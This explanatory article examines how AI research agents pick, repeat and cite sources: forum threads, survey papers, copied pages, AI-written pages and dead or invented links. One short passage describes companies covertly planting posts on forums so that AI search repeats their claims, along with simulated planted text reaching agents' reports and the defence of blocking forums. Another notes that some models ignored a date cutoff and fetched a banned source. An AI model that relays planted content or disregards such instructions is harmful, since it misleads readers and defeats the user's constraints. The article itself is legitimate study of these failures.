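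High recurrence isn't bad in itself. A recall notice, for example, should come up every time. The measure also doesn't show whether the agent trusted or cited the page. But high recurrence does undermine the common practice of checking an answer by asking again in different words, because if both answers rest on the same thread, their agreement adds almost no evidence that they are correct.

Recurrence varied a lot by topic. For the 22 questions on Amazon Prime and Amazon's customer service, STORM retrieved 36 user-generated pages more than once. For the 22 on weight-loss supplements, it retrieved only one such page repeatedly, perhaps because health authorities and similar sites filled the results.

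### Planted posts and the cost of blocking forums

In simulations on the three open systems, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov found that a short text planted on a frequently retrieved page can enter an agent's reports.

Moderators of r/Biohackers, a subreddit about improving one's own body, say companies selling peptides and hormone therapy have already been posting there covertly so that chatbots would pick up their claims (404 Media, *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*). The subreddit banned new standalone posts on both subjects and moved discussion of them to weekly threads (Tech Newsday, *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search*, 2026). Covert advertising on forums is older than AI search. Kamiński and colleagues found 22 replies promoting a probiotic brand among the Polish posts, which date from 2010 to 2018.

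To defend against text planted on these platforms, the Cornell Tech researchers blocked all eight in Co-STORM. This kept the planted text out of its reports but made the reports slightly worse. An LLM judge's average score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and a measure of how much the sources differed from one another fell from 0.604 to 0.585. The agent retrieved 2.3 fewer pages per question than the original 12.5 and didn't run extra searches to replace them.

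Blocking forums lowered the score by only 0.04 points, but the loss of useful evidence may be larger. The researchers warn that the judge's scores mostly reflect how well the model writes, so they are a poor measure of lost first-hand detail. A report on canceling a cable contract could lose the one tip that gets a customer past the phone menu and still read just as well. The test also covered only one system. Blocking forums looks worthwhile for a question about a drug's average effect, but probably not for one about whether a pram survives its second winter.

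### Checking a cited thread

A reader who finds a forum thread behind an important claim can ask five questions about it:

- Could the person who posted this have seen it for themselves?
- Does the report present it as that person's experience, or as a general fact?
- Do the date, the replies or a later edit change the answer?
- Does anyone stand to make money if readers believe it?
- Who would know better, and does the report cite them?

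Suppose a report cites a forum thread for the sentence "Some patients on dorvexin write that the nausea faded after a month". The patients could know this, and the sentence doesn't overstate what they wrote. If the replies don't contradict it and nobody in the thread is selling a nausea remedy, the citation is fine. The thread can't support the claim "Dorvexin prevents three migraine days a month", because no patient can know what would have happened on a placebo. The trial report could show that, so the reader should look for it before reading any more of the thread.

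A carefully planted post can pass the first three questions, and the reader may be unable to answer the fourth. The fourth question matters more when a decision involves more money or risk.

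## Survey papers, encyclopedias and other summaries cited in place of the original

A survey paper, which describes and compares other researchers' work, looks more respectable than a forum thread, so few readers will wonder whether the agent should have cited something else. The most direct claim that research agents rely on surveys instead of originals comes from Azime and colleagues, who based it on a handful of reports from early 2025 and didn't count the surveys cited. Larger studies have since compared agents' references with those of human experts, but they didn't count surveys either.

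### Six reports on African languages

Azime and colleagues tested how well agents cover research that is hard to find. They started from three published surveys of natural language processing (NLP, the field that builds software for human language) for the languages of Ethiopia, Nigeria and Kenya. They turned the questions covered in these surveys into one long prompt and, changing only the country, used it to get six reports from OpenAI's and Google's research agents, one per country from each agent.

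The three authors rated the reports themselves, using the published surveys as a reference. Their rating sheet has six parts:

- coverage of the field
- hallucination, meaning plausible information that no reliable source confirms
- correctness of sources
- validity of the information and links
- how recent the information is
- comparison with an ordinary Google search

Raters score each question from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The scale is lopsided because "neutral" is 3, which leaves three grades of disagreement and two of agreement. A rater who answered "neutral" to every question would give a report 60% of the maximum score.

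The sheet's questions on correctness of sources cover whether the sources are verifiable and authoritative, whether the agent puts credible and influential papers first, and whether its way of extracting information takes account of specialist knowledge. The validity questions cover whether the links work and how the agent handles broken or outdated ones, but also whether it can tell credible sources from others, whether it explains how it ranked them, and whether the content agrees with independent sources. A low validity score could therefore mean dead links or badly chosen pages. No question directly covers whether the agent cited an original or a summary.

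The raters reported that both agents had trouble identifying where information came from and relied mostly on survey papers and other summaries. Both agents also linked to social media such as Facebook and Reddit. Misinformation was not especially common. Both agents did worse than average at finding the most valuable research, and the raters found better choices, newer work and broader coverage through ordinary Google searches.

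Six reports can't establish much about research agents in general, and the researchers say they draw only broad conclusions. Even if all six reports relied mainly on surveys, an agent that does so only 61% of the time would produce six such reports in a row about one time in 20 (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). Each agent wrote only three reports, and an agent that relies mainly on surveys just 37% of the time would produce three in a row equally often. The paper also doesn't give the number of survey citations, so we don't know what "mostly" means. All three raters were co-authors of the Ethiopian survey, so for two of the six reports they were comparing an agent's work with their own.

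The prompt may partly explain what they saw. It included instructions to look for community projects and "ongoing grassroots NLP efforts", and a Facebook group may be such a project's only public page. It listed academic databases to search but had no instruction to prefer original papers over surveys or to exclude existing surveys. An agent that has to write a survey of Ethiopian NLP will find few pages that match the request better than the existing survey.

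### Comparisons with experts' reference lists

For *ReportBench*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took 100 peer-reviewed survey papers and had a language model write, for each, a request that the survey would answer perfectly. Each request included a cutoff date, partly to stop agents from finding the survey itself. Some models ignored the date and fetched the survey anyway, so the researchers added an explicit ban on citing it. They don't report how often models fetched the survey, but the behavior shows that models will use a ready-made summary even when an instruction should have excluded it.

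With the ban in place, they compared each report's references with those of the expert survey. The tests ran in July 2025.

| Agent | References per report | Share that also appear in the expert survey | Share of the expert survey's references found |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 9.9 | 38.5% | 3.3% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 32.4 | 14.5% | 3.6% |

The expert surveys had 153 references on average, so an agent that cites ten papers can't cover many of them. The third column is more informative. Google's agent cited over three times as many sources but found only about one more of the experts' choices per report. But we can't tell whether its other references were surveys, web pages or good original papers that the experts had left out.

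Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *DeepScholar-Bench*, set a narrower task. They gave each system the abstract of a recent computer science paper and asked for its "related work" section, the part that describes earlier research. There were 63 papers, and the systems could search only arXiv, an online archive of research papers. One of the measures compares how famous the cited papers are:

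document importance = median citations of the system's sources ÷ median citations of the human authors' sources

OpenAI's research agent scored 0.124 out of a maximum of 1, and every other system scored 0.026 or less. If the human authors' typical source had 1,000 citations, the OpenAI agent's typical source would have had about 124. Well-known surveys tend to collect many citations, so these low scores are mild evidence that agents don't fill their reports with them. Agents could still prefer obscure surveys.

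This result seems to contradict research on which papers language models favor. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked whether references from ten models exist. Those it confirmed had a median of 359 to 1,132 citations, depending on the model, compared with medians between 50 and 100 for the study's four fields. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) describes earlier experiments by Algaba and colleagues, in which models also favored recent papers, short titles and prestigious journals.

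Two differences probably explain most of the conflict. The first comparison is with all papers in a field, while Patel and colleagues compared systems with human authors, who also prefer famous papers. How a system finds papers probably matters too, since a model that generates references from its training will mostly produce frequently mentioned ones, while a search engine that matches text may not take fame into account. The librarian Aaron Tay makes a similar point about academic search in *What Academic "Deep Research" Is Really For*, where he says tools that follow citations from paper to paper tend to find more highly cited work than tools that search by meaning.

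Models also have preferences that don't depend on fame. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models random sets of 30 real papers on one machine-learning technique and let them cite at most ten. The researchers kept the titles and abstracts but invented the authors, shuffled the years and hid the citation counts. The tenth of the papers that each model cited most received 23.3% to 30.2% of its citations, compared with 15.6% under random choice, and the models largely favored the same papers. Eight human experts who did part of the same task showed no comparable shared preference.

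The models tended to choose papers on core methods and theory over applied work. That might matter for a subject like Ethiopian NLP, where much of the research consists of datasets and tools for a single language. If agents skip these papers but cite a survey that describes them, the report will include the work only as the survey summarizes it. This is a guess, since the experiment did not cover surveys or African languages.

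Tests in medicine suggest that agents can find original studies when the task calls for them. In *Deep Research Agents*, a 2026 review of such tests, Wong, Ong and colleagues describe one that some of them also worked on, which compared agents with a published review of myopia risk. The agents from OpenAI and Perplexity could identify studies that met the myopia review's criteria and extracted mostly accurate descriptions from them. None of the agents tested could combine the studies' numbers properly. In radiology, agents from OpenAI and Google found mostly relevant papers but missed a fair number. So the reliance on surveys in the six African-language reports may be due as much to the request as to the agents.

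### Why an agent might choose a summary

Several explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is indirect.

A survey resembles a broad question more closely than any original paper does. Someone who asks "what do we know about new migraine drugs?" will find a review with nearly that title, while the dorvexin trial report covers only one drug. Wan and colleagues showed that a paragraph is more convincing to models when it opens by stating the question. They didn't compare surveys with original papers, so applying their result here is conjecture.

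One survey can also replace a lot of reading. The human-written sections in *DeepScholar-Bench* cited 23 sources on average. Opening 23 papers takes at least 23 tool calls, while opening a survey that describes all of them takes one or two. Anthropic's system allowed a single subagent 20 calls in mid-2025. This difference probably affects how often agents cite surveys, but none of the studies here tested it directly by raising the limit and checking whether the share of surveys among citations fell.

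Paywalls only partly explain why agents cite summaries instead of originals. Wong and colleagues argue that agents' dependence on free text could bias them toward certain sources, and in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* between 77% and 92% of each model's confirmed references were free to read. But this evidence doesn't compare summaries with originals, and surveys often appear in the same journals as the studies they describe, behind the same paywall. Most NLP papers are free, so paywalls can't explain much of what Azime and colleagues saw. They better explain citations of encyclopedias and health websites, which are nearly always free even when the trial report isn't.

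Finally, an agent may cite a summary without having chosen it over the original, because its notes contain only the summary's URL.

### What a figure loses on the way

An agent that cites a summary depends on somebody else having read the original correctly. Suppose a review article takes dorvexin's benefit of one day a month from the trial report. A health encyclopedia takes it from the review, and a list of "the 10 best new migraine drugs" takes it from the encyclopedia. If each writer gets the figure right with probability 0.9, the chance that it survives all three retellings is

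0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73

The agent's own report is a fourth retelling, which lowers the chance to about 0.66. After seven retellings, it is below one half. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody checks the original. A single writer who reads the trial report can correct the figure for all later retellings.

Real error rates depend on what counts as an error. Patel and colleagues checked a small sample of the human-written sections by hand. They estimated that about 90% of citations supported at least one claim in their sentence, and that sources fully supported about 85% of sentences. Agents can do much worse. In a dermatology test that Wong and colleagues describe, more than half of the cited statements from OpenAI's agent misrepresented the source in some way, though many of the errors were subtle and might not change a figure.

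In *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (2019), people summarized scientific studies in chains. Outcomes and conclusions suffered most, while details such as a study's duration held up better. For dorvexin, a summary might keep the number of weeks the trial lasted but lose the comparison with placebo.

Language models also distort text when they pass it along. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) sent English news articles through repeated translation, for example into Thai and back, and found that longer chains generally distorted the text more. The size of the effect may not carry over to today's agents, because translation is different from summarizing and one of the models tested was the small Llama 3.1 8B.

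### Five pages that copy one study

Repeating one study's result also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that dorvexin prevents one migraine day a month. You then find a page that supports the claim, and such a page is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75%. If five such pages rest on five separate studies, the odds become 3⁵:1, or 243:1, a probability of more than 99%. If all five copy one study, the odds stay at 3:1, because the other four pages would exist whether or not the study was right.

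*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested whether models distinguish independent sources from pages that repeat a single source. For each of 100 invented claims, it gave the models five pages that repeated the claim and whose citations all led back to one weak source. One claim was the founding date of a town called Veramoor, which came from an anonymous forum post whose author admitted to guessing. Seven of the 12 models presented such claims as established fact in 29% to 96% of cases, while the other five did so in 5% or fewer. Those five still accepted most claims that rested on independent records, so their low rates didn't come from treating every claim as uncertain.

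A second test removed the admission of guessing and gave every page the same neutral tone. Only the citations showed whether the pages shared an origin. The table shows, for some of the models, how many of 100 claims each called established.

| Model | Pages share one origin | Pages rest on two independent origins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 93 |
| o3 | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 | 62 |
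| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had accepted none of the weak claims in the first test, but here it accepted more than half of those with a single origin. It had apparently reacted to the wording of the forum post and paid little attention to the pattern of citations. This case is more worrying for research agents, because researchers who run a trial badly don't usually write that they were guessing. The test is also easier than the web in one respect, because every page in it shows where its information came from, while many real pages don't.

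Exact copies may be less of a problem than reworded ones. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models give an exact repetition much less weight than a new message. This is in tension with the strong repetition effects that Schuster and colleagues measured in small open models, although a repeated text can carry less weight than a new one and still carry some. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, on copied news reports. Both counted the reports and ignored a note that the reports shared a source. A program that looks for similar text never recognized an article as a copy if a language model had rewritten it.

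Models can also lose track of a source's weakness when they work from their own notes. When Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly about the sourcing of the 100 weak claims, it judged 97 correctly. But when it had to answer from its own written summary of the pages, it called 76 of the claims established. Attaching its earlier judgment to the summary as a separate label cut that to 3. This looks like a simple improvement for systems in which subagents send notes to a lead agent, provided that the first judgment is right, because the models also relied on the labels when they were wrong. The tests covered only one claim at a time, while a research report contains dozens.

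### When a summary is the better citation

Wikipedia and medicine both have long experience of weighing sources, and both often favor secondary sources over originals. Wikipedia's policy is that editors should base articles mainly on reliable secondary sources. They may cite a primary source for plain facts that any reader could check there, but they need a secondary source for an interpretation. In medicine, systematic reviews, which search for every study on a question by a stated method, usually rank above single trials.

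An example shows why medicine prefers systematic reviews to single trials. Suppose four more trials of dorvexin follow the first, all of the same size, and the five find benefits over placebo of 1.0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 migraine days a month. The average is 0.5. An agent that cites the first trial for "dorvexin prevents one migraine day a month" reports an original source accurately, but tells the reader that the drug works twice as well as the evidence suggests. Citing a systematic review would have prevented this error. A review should also list each trial once, however many articles repeat it, so that copies don't count as extra evidence.

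If a systematic review averages the results of five trials and gets 0.5, the review is the primary source for that figure, because none of the trial reports contains it. Similarly, a survey paper is the primary source for its conclusion that most research on Ethiopian languages concerns Amharic, since no single paper on Amharic could show that. Whether a source is an original or a summary therefore depends on the claim it is cited for.

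| Claim in the report | Better citation | Why |
|---|---|---|
| In the first trial, patients on dorvexin had one fewer migraine day a month than patients on placebo | The trial report | The figure first appeared there |
| Across five trials, the average benefit was half a day | The systematic review | The review calculated the average |
| No published trial has tested dorvexin in children | A recent systematic review | Only a thorough search can support a claim that something is missing |
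| The regulator approved dorvexin in March | The regulator's notice | The notice is the decision |
| Specialists disagree about whether the benefit is worth the price | A review article that sets out both sides | One specialist's paper shows only one view |

The preference for secondary sources doesn't apply to every summary. Wikipedia uses the term for published work by people who know the subject, and it tells editors not to cite other Wikipedia articles. A systematic review can be out of date, include badly run trials, or be funded by the maker of the drug it evaluates. A large, careful trial published after the review may well be the better source, even for the average effect.

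AI search tools cite Wikipedia more freely than Wikipedia's own articles do. An audit in *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) found that Wikipedia was the most-cited website, with 3.6% of all citations. Citing it is reasonable for background, such as what a migraine is. For a disputed number, it is nearly always better to cite the source in the article's footnote, which an agent can see when it has the article open.

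Tay thinks academic research tools are mainly valuable for orienting someone in an unfamiliar field, who will then read the papers. He describes how one of them, Undermind, identifies a field's foundational work by finding papers relevant to the question and checking which earlier papers they cite most. A research agent could likewise use a survey to find papers to read. This would require extra tool calls, and the agent would miss any papers the survey left out.

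By this standard, part of the complaint about the six African-language reports is weaker. The agents had to describe the state of a field, and citing a survey for which languages get the most research seems fine. Citing one for the size of a dataset or the accuracy of a translation system is a fault, because the original paper reports those figures. Azime and colleagues don't separate the two kinds of claim, so their finding could describe a serious problem or mostly sensible behavior.

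### Summaries that a language model wrote

The argument for secondary sources assumes that a knowledgeable person read the originals, which isn't true for a growing number of pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to search-augmented versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. They could extract text from 19,154 of these pages and ran it through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Pangram flagged 3,056 pages, or about 16% of those it checked.

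| System | Share of readable cited pages flagged as AI-written |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

The true share is probably higher. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 texts by humans, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-written. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-written pages among those cited, the total would be around 23%. The estimate is rough because humans may have written some of the 105 articles, and the detector may do better or worse on pages that aren't news. Health answers had the highest share of flagged pages among the three subjects.

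A flagged page can still be accurate, and it can be a primary source. Some were on PubMed Central, a US government archive of medical papers. A trial report is still a primary source if the researcher who ran the trial had a language model polish it. Other flagged pages are clearly summaries, including 28 from Factually, a self-described "AI-powered research tool", so one AI search tool was citing the output of another. The audit included no check of the pages' accuracy, and it covered quick answers, not the reports of research agents.

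Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia that Gemini relied on more than ordinary search did for questions about politicians, raises the same problem on a larger scale. An agent that has learned to trust encyclopedias may trust it too, because it looks like one. If a Grokipedia article draws on the Wikipedia article about the same person, a report that cites both has only one source for the claim, and a checker would struggle to spot this from the wording. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* tried a method that checks whether a page adds any new names or quotations. The method caught most of phi4's rewrites, but only 17% of ordinary news reports that drew on the same source. An invented detail can also make it miss a copy.

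## Measuring whether a link works and whether the page ever existed

For most links, validity is the easiest of the four questions to answer, because a program can test a link in seconds. Other links are harder to judge because some servers block programs but not human visitors, some sites return an error page with a code that means success, and web archives lack copies of many real pages. Researchers handle these cases differently, and their choices can change the measured failure rate for the same set of links from 5% to 20%.

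### From an address to a label

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked two large sets of links. The first came from answers to DeepResearch Bench, a test with 100 research questions in Chinese and English. The test's makers had already collected answers from 23 systems, and the paper analyzed ten of these systems, including OpenAI's and Google's research agents. The second set came from answers by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 to questions that experts in 32 fields wrote for ExpertQA.

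Their procedure has five steps:

1. Extract the addresses. In the first set, a program searched each answer for text that starts like a web address. In the second, it read the lists of pages that the companies' search tools return.
2. Request each page. The program presents itself as an ordinary browser and asks the server for the page's status.
3. Sort the responses. The code 200 means success, and codes from 400 upward mean an error. An error, a timeout or a failed connection makes a link "non-resolving".
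4. Set aside the 403 responses. This code means "forbidden", and it usually comes from a working site that blocks programs.
5. Look up each non-resolving address in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages. If it has a copy from any date, the URL is stale. If it has none, the URL counts as hallucinated.

Every non-resolving address gets one of the last two labels, so

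hallucinated = non-resolving − stale

For OpenAI's agent, 10.1% of links did not resolve (6.6% were stale and 3.5% were hallucinated). The table shows seven of the ten systems in the first set.

| System | Links checked | Non-resolving | Stale | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.2% |
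| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |

Across all ten systems, 3% to 13% of links were hallucinated and 5% to 18% did not resolve. Rao and colleagues report 53,090 links for this set, but the counts for the ten systems add up to only 23,269. The larger number probably covers all 23 systems in the benchmark.

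Research agents cite so many links that even a modest percentage of dead ones can mean several per report. OpenAI's agent averaged 41.2 links per report, of which 10.1%, or about 4, were dead. Gemini's averaged 113.1, of which 18.5%, or about 21, were dead. Someone who tried ten random links from Gemini's reports would have had an 87% chance of finding at least one dead link (1 − 0.815¹⁰).

### Differences by field

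The second set contains 168,021 addresses, of which 8.2% did not resolve. The rate ranged from 5.4% for business questions to 11.4% for theology. For medicine it was 10.8% overall, but 17.4% for Claude, 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini. Rao and colleagues suggest that medical pages move or disappear as clinical guidelines change. That may be true, but it would affect all three models, so most of Claude's excess probably has another cause, such as the pages its search tool returns.

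These figures mostly describe retrieved sources, although Rao's team calls them citations. For GPT-5.1, the team took the addresses from the "sources" field, which OpenAI's documentation describes as the complete list of addresses the model consulted, often longer than the list it cites. For Claude, they used the search results. The share of dead links in Claude's answer to a question about dorvexin may therefore not be 17%, because Claude may have left out many of the dead links it retrieved.

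### Do research agents invent more links?

Rao and colleagues conclude that research agents hallucinate addresses more often than search-augmented models. They pooled the links from the two agents and found a rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the eight search-augmented models. The difference is far too large to be due to chance.

But this result mostly reflects Gemini, which supplied 73% of the pooled links and about 91% of the hallucinated ones. OpenAI's agent, at 3.5%, did better than the search-augmented average and better than all four of OpenAI's search-augmented models, which ranged from 5.4% to 8.8%, though those four samples are small. Google's agent did much worse than Google's own search-augmented models, which had rates of 4.6% and 4.8%. Since one agent did better than its maker's search-augmented models and the other did worse, the result can't support a general claim about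 research agents.

The evidence is a little stronger for dead links of any kind, since both agents had rates above the search-augmented average of 6.8%. But most of the dead links from OpenAI's agent were stale, meaning the pages had once existed.

Rao's team suggests that an agent that combines many pages may also blend their addresses into a plausible one that doesn't exist, while OpenAI's agent may be limited to addresses it has visited. Outsiders can't check this without access to the products' internal workings. The number of links doesn't seem to explain the differences in failure rate. In the second set, Gemini had the fewest addresses per question (10.7) and the lowest failure rate, but Claude, with 28.3, had a higher rate than GPT-5.1, with 46.4.

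### Real pages that no archive saved

The word "hallucinated" claims more than the test can show. A real page that died before any archive saved it gets the same label as an invented one. If an archive holds a share *a* of the real pages that have died, then

measured hallucinated = invented + (1 − *a*) × real pages that died

Suppose 100 of an agent's 1,000 links are dead. The agent invented 30 of them, and the other 70 once led to real pages. If the archive holds 80% of those 70 pages, the test labels 56 links as stale and 44 as hallucinated, so it reports a hallucination rate of 4.4% when the true rate is 3%.

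Rao and colleagues acknowledge this problem in a footnote but still call their hallucination rates conservative lower bounds, mainly because they excluded unclear responses such as 403s, some of which may hide dead pages. Excluding them could make the count of dead links too low, but it doesn't show how many of the dead links were invented. Even the count of dead links may not be a lower bound, because the procedure treats a failed connection as a dead page. When the researchers opened 65 addresses that had failed to connect in a real browser, 52.3% belonged to working sites.

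Newer data suggest that missing archive copies account for many of the links labeled hallucinated. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a similar test on links from conversations that 613 people had donated. For ChatGPT, the test labeled as hallucinated 2.00% of the cited addresses that had appeared in the search results, but only 0.97% of those that hadn't. If the label mainly caught invented addresses, the first rate should be lower, because the model didn't invent the addresses its search tool returned. More likely, most of the labeled pages from the search results were real, but no archive had saved them. Claude's rates do differ in the expected direction, at 1.11% and 3.09%, but the second rests on only eight links.

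Archive coverage is also getting worse for some of the sites that agents use. Wired counted 241 sites that block the Internet Archive's crawler, including 23 news organizations such as USA Today and the New York Times (reported in Fortune, 2026). Gizmodo's *Reddit Is Blocking the Wayback Machine From Archiving Posts* reports that Reddit blocked the crawler from most of its site in 2025, after finding that AI companies were scraping its posts from the archive. If someone starts a thread about dorvexin today and deletes it next month, an agent that cited it in between will appear to have invented the address.

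### Newer systems

The systems in the first set date from 2025, and the companies have replaced most of them. The next table gives the rates Amani and colleagues found for cited links that came from search results. The first four rows come from the donated conversations, and the last three come from prompts the researchers themselves sent to newer models.

| System | Links checked | Hallucinated | Stale | Unclear |
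|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 159,580 | 2.0% | 1.6% | 10.4% |
| Claude | 5,409 | 1.1% | 1.4% | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek | 7,610 | 1.7% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| Grok | 1,943 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.3 | 526 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 11.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6,790 | 1.8% | 1.0% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 4,364 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 7.0% |

These rates are far below the 3% to 13% from the older systems, but they don't prove that links have improved. The study covers chat answers in general and gives no separate figures for research agents. It also counts a page as dead only if the server returns 404 ("not found") or 410 ("gone"), and classes timeouts and server errors as unclear. Part of the difference may be a real improvement, and part comes from this narrower definition.

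### Blocked pages

Blocked pages are the biggest obstacle to comparing studies. In the second set, 6.6% of Gemini's addresses and 17.0% of Claude's returned a 403 error. The researchers were right not to count these as failures, because when they opened a sample of 383 in a real browser, 99.7% belonged to working sites. Counting every 403 as a failure would have raised Claude's failure rate from 9.4% to about 26% and Gemini's from 4.2% to about 11%.

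Many of these responses came from journal publishers such as ScienceDirect and Oxford University Press. A checker who counts 403s as failures will penalize a model for consulting journals, and the model could improve its score by using a health blog that doesn't block automated requests.

Reddit causes the same trouble with a different code. It limits how quickly a program can request pages, and answers 429 ("too many requests") when a program exceeds the limit. GPT-5.1 had 15,273 Reddit addresses, or 18.2% of its total. That is a share of the pages it consulted, so it doesn't compare with the shares of ChatGPT's citations given earlier. Rao and colleagues found that Reddit links opened when they tried some one at a time, and counted all of them as working. The choice has a large effect on GPT-5.1's failure rate:

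- 8.5% if every Reddit link works
- 10.4% if the Reddit links are left out
- 26.7% if every Reddit link is a failure

The last figure is almost certainly wrong, but a careless checker would have concluded from it that more than a quarter of the model's links were dead.

Counting failed links more strictly doesn't always produce a worse score. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) counts 403 errors, timeouts and blocked pages as failures, yet the leading models in its test had link scores of 94% to 100%. The software used in the test can load pages that depend on scripts, which may have helped it reach more pages.

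The next table applies three sets of rules to the same 100 invented links, none of them to Reddit.

| Response | Number of links | Rao and colleagues | Amani and colleagues | Onweller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200, success | 80 | Works | Works | Works |
| 403, forbidden | 9 | Not a failure | Unclear | Failure |
| 404, not found | 5 | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| 429, too many requests | 3 | Failure | Unclear | Failure |
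| Timeout | 3 | Failure | Unclear | Failure |
| Failure rate | | 11% | 5% | 20% |

Blocking also distorts studies of what the cited pages contain. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, tried to download every page that ten search-augmented models had cited in the spring of 2026. They retrieved 58.3% of the 396,670 different pages. Downloads failed much more often for forums and question-and-answer sites (67.9%) and for social media and blogs (55.0%). The researchers could score only the pages they had retrieved, so most of the forum pages were left out. They estimate that including the missing pages would raise the share of unsuitable sources by 7 to 9 percentage points for high-stakes subjects such as health and money. A study that ignored its failed downloads could therefore greatly understate how much a model relies on forums.

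### Pages that load without their content

A page can also return 200 without its main content. For *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, Zhang (2026) fetched thousands of pages in October 2026 with a simple program that doesn't run scripts. Of the pages that returned 200, 20.9% lacked their main content. Some were empty frames that a script would have filled in, and others were CAPTCHAs or error messages. A language model assigned these labels. A closer review of a sample lowered the estimate for one part of the data from 25.5% to 20.0%, so "about a fifth" seems fair.

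Someone with an ordinary browser would see the missing text on many of these pages, so this doesn't mean that a fifth of working links are bad for the reader. The missing text matters more for an agent that reads pages with a simple program, and for researchers who check its citations the same way. Loading each page in a full browser helps, but it took about 12 times as long, and some pages failed only in the browser.

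Some sites return 200 for addresses that never existed. Zhang requested an address made of random characters on each site, and 13.1% of the sites that responded reported success. Many of these showed an error message or the homepage. An invented address on one of these sites would pass the link test. If 13.1% of Gemini's invented addresses were on such sites, its measured rate of 13.3% would correspond to a true rate of about 15.3% (13.3 ÷ 0.869). This error lowers the measured rate, while missing archive copies raise it, and nobody has measured which effect is larger for research agents.

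Zhang also revisited 4,795 pages that AI systems had cited in the original ExpertQA dataset from 2023. By status code alone, 11.8% were dead. The share rose to 16.0% when it included pages that returned a 200 status code but showed an error, a different page or an unused domain.

The effect on checks of citation support was larger. Zhang asked a language model whether live pages still supported claims they had supported in 2023. When every 200 response was treated as the real page, 21.9% of the claims seemed to have lost their support. After unusable responses were removed, the figure was 5.8%. Most of the apparent loss came from the model treating CAPTCHAs and error messages as the source.

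Zhang's best simple rule for detecting these pages flags a response if it has fewer than 930 characters of text, the address redirects to the homepage, or the page resembles what the site returns for a made-up address. It caught 79% of the unusable pages and wrongly flagged about 6% of the good ones.

### Ordinary link decay

Links chosen by people also stop working. Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38% of the web pages that existed in 2013 were gone a decade later, a loss of about 4.7% a year if the rate was constant. Rao and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which over 70% of the links in the *Harvard Law Review* and half of those in US Supreme Court opinions no longer led to the original material. This is a stricter test than checking whether a page opens, and many of those links were years old.

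If a research agent's sources decay at the average rate, a report with 113 links will lose about five in its first year, even if they all worked at first. This makes it hard to assign blame for stale links. The answers in DeepResearch Bench were months old when Rao's team published its results in April 2026, so some of the 6.6% of links from OpenAI's agent that were stale may have worked when the agent cited them. Others may have come from a search index that still listed dead pages.

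Because links decay, it is odd that four of OpenAI's search-augmented models had no stale links. Even a model that invents some addresses also cites real pages, and a few of those should have gone offline since. The four models had 1,421 links between them, so a loss of 1% would have produced about 14 dead pages, most of them probably with archived copies. Rao's team takes the lack of stale links as a sign that the models had invented every dead address, but it could also mean that the archive lookup failed for these models.

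### Agents that check their own links

A program can find most dead links, so an agent can run one before it delivers its answer. Rao's team released an 83-line program, urlhealth, for this purpose. Its page on PyPI, a download site for Python software, lists four labels: live for a 200 response, dead for a 404 with an archived copy, likely hallucinated for a 404 without one, and unknown for everything else.

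The researchers gave the tool to three models and asked them 435 of the ExpertQA questions. The models could check their links, replace the bad ones and check again. The share of dead or hallucinated links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers calculated that these reductions ranged from 6-fold to 79-fold.

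The exact size of the improvement is doubtful. A more detailed breakdown in the same paper gives 2.4%, 0.7% and 0.5% for the final links, which would imply a roughly 7- to 10-fold improvement. GPT-5.1's starting rate is also strange, because the main procedure gave the same model 8.5% and urlhealth counts fewer kinds of error as failures. Either way, the tool removed most of the links it could identify as bad.

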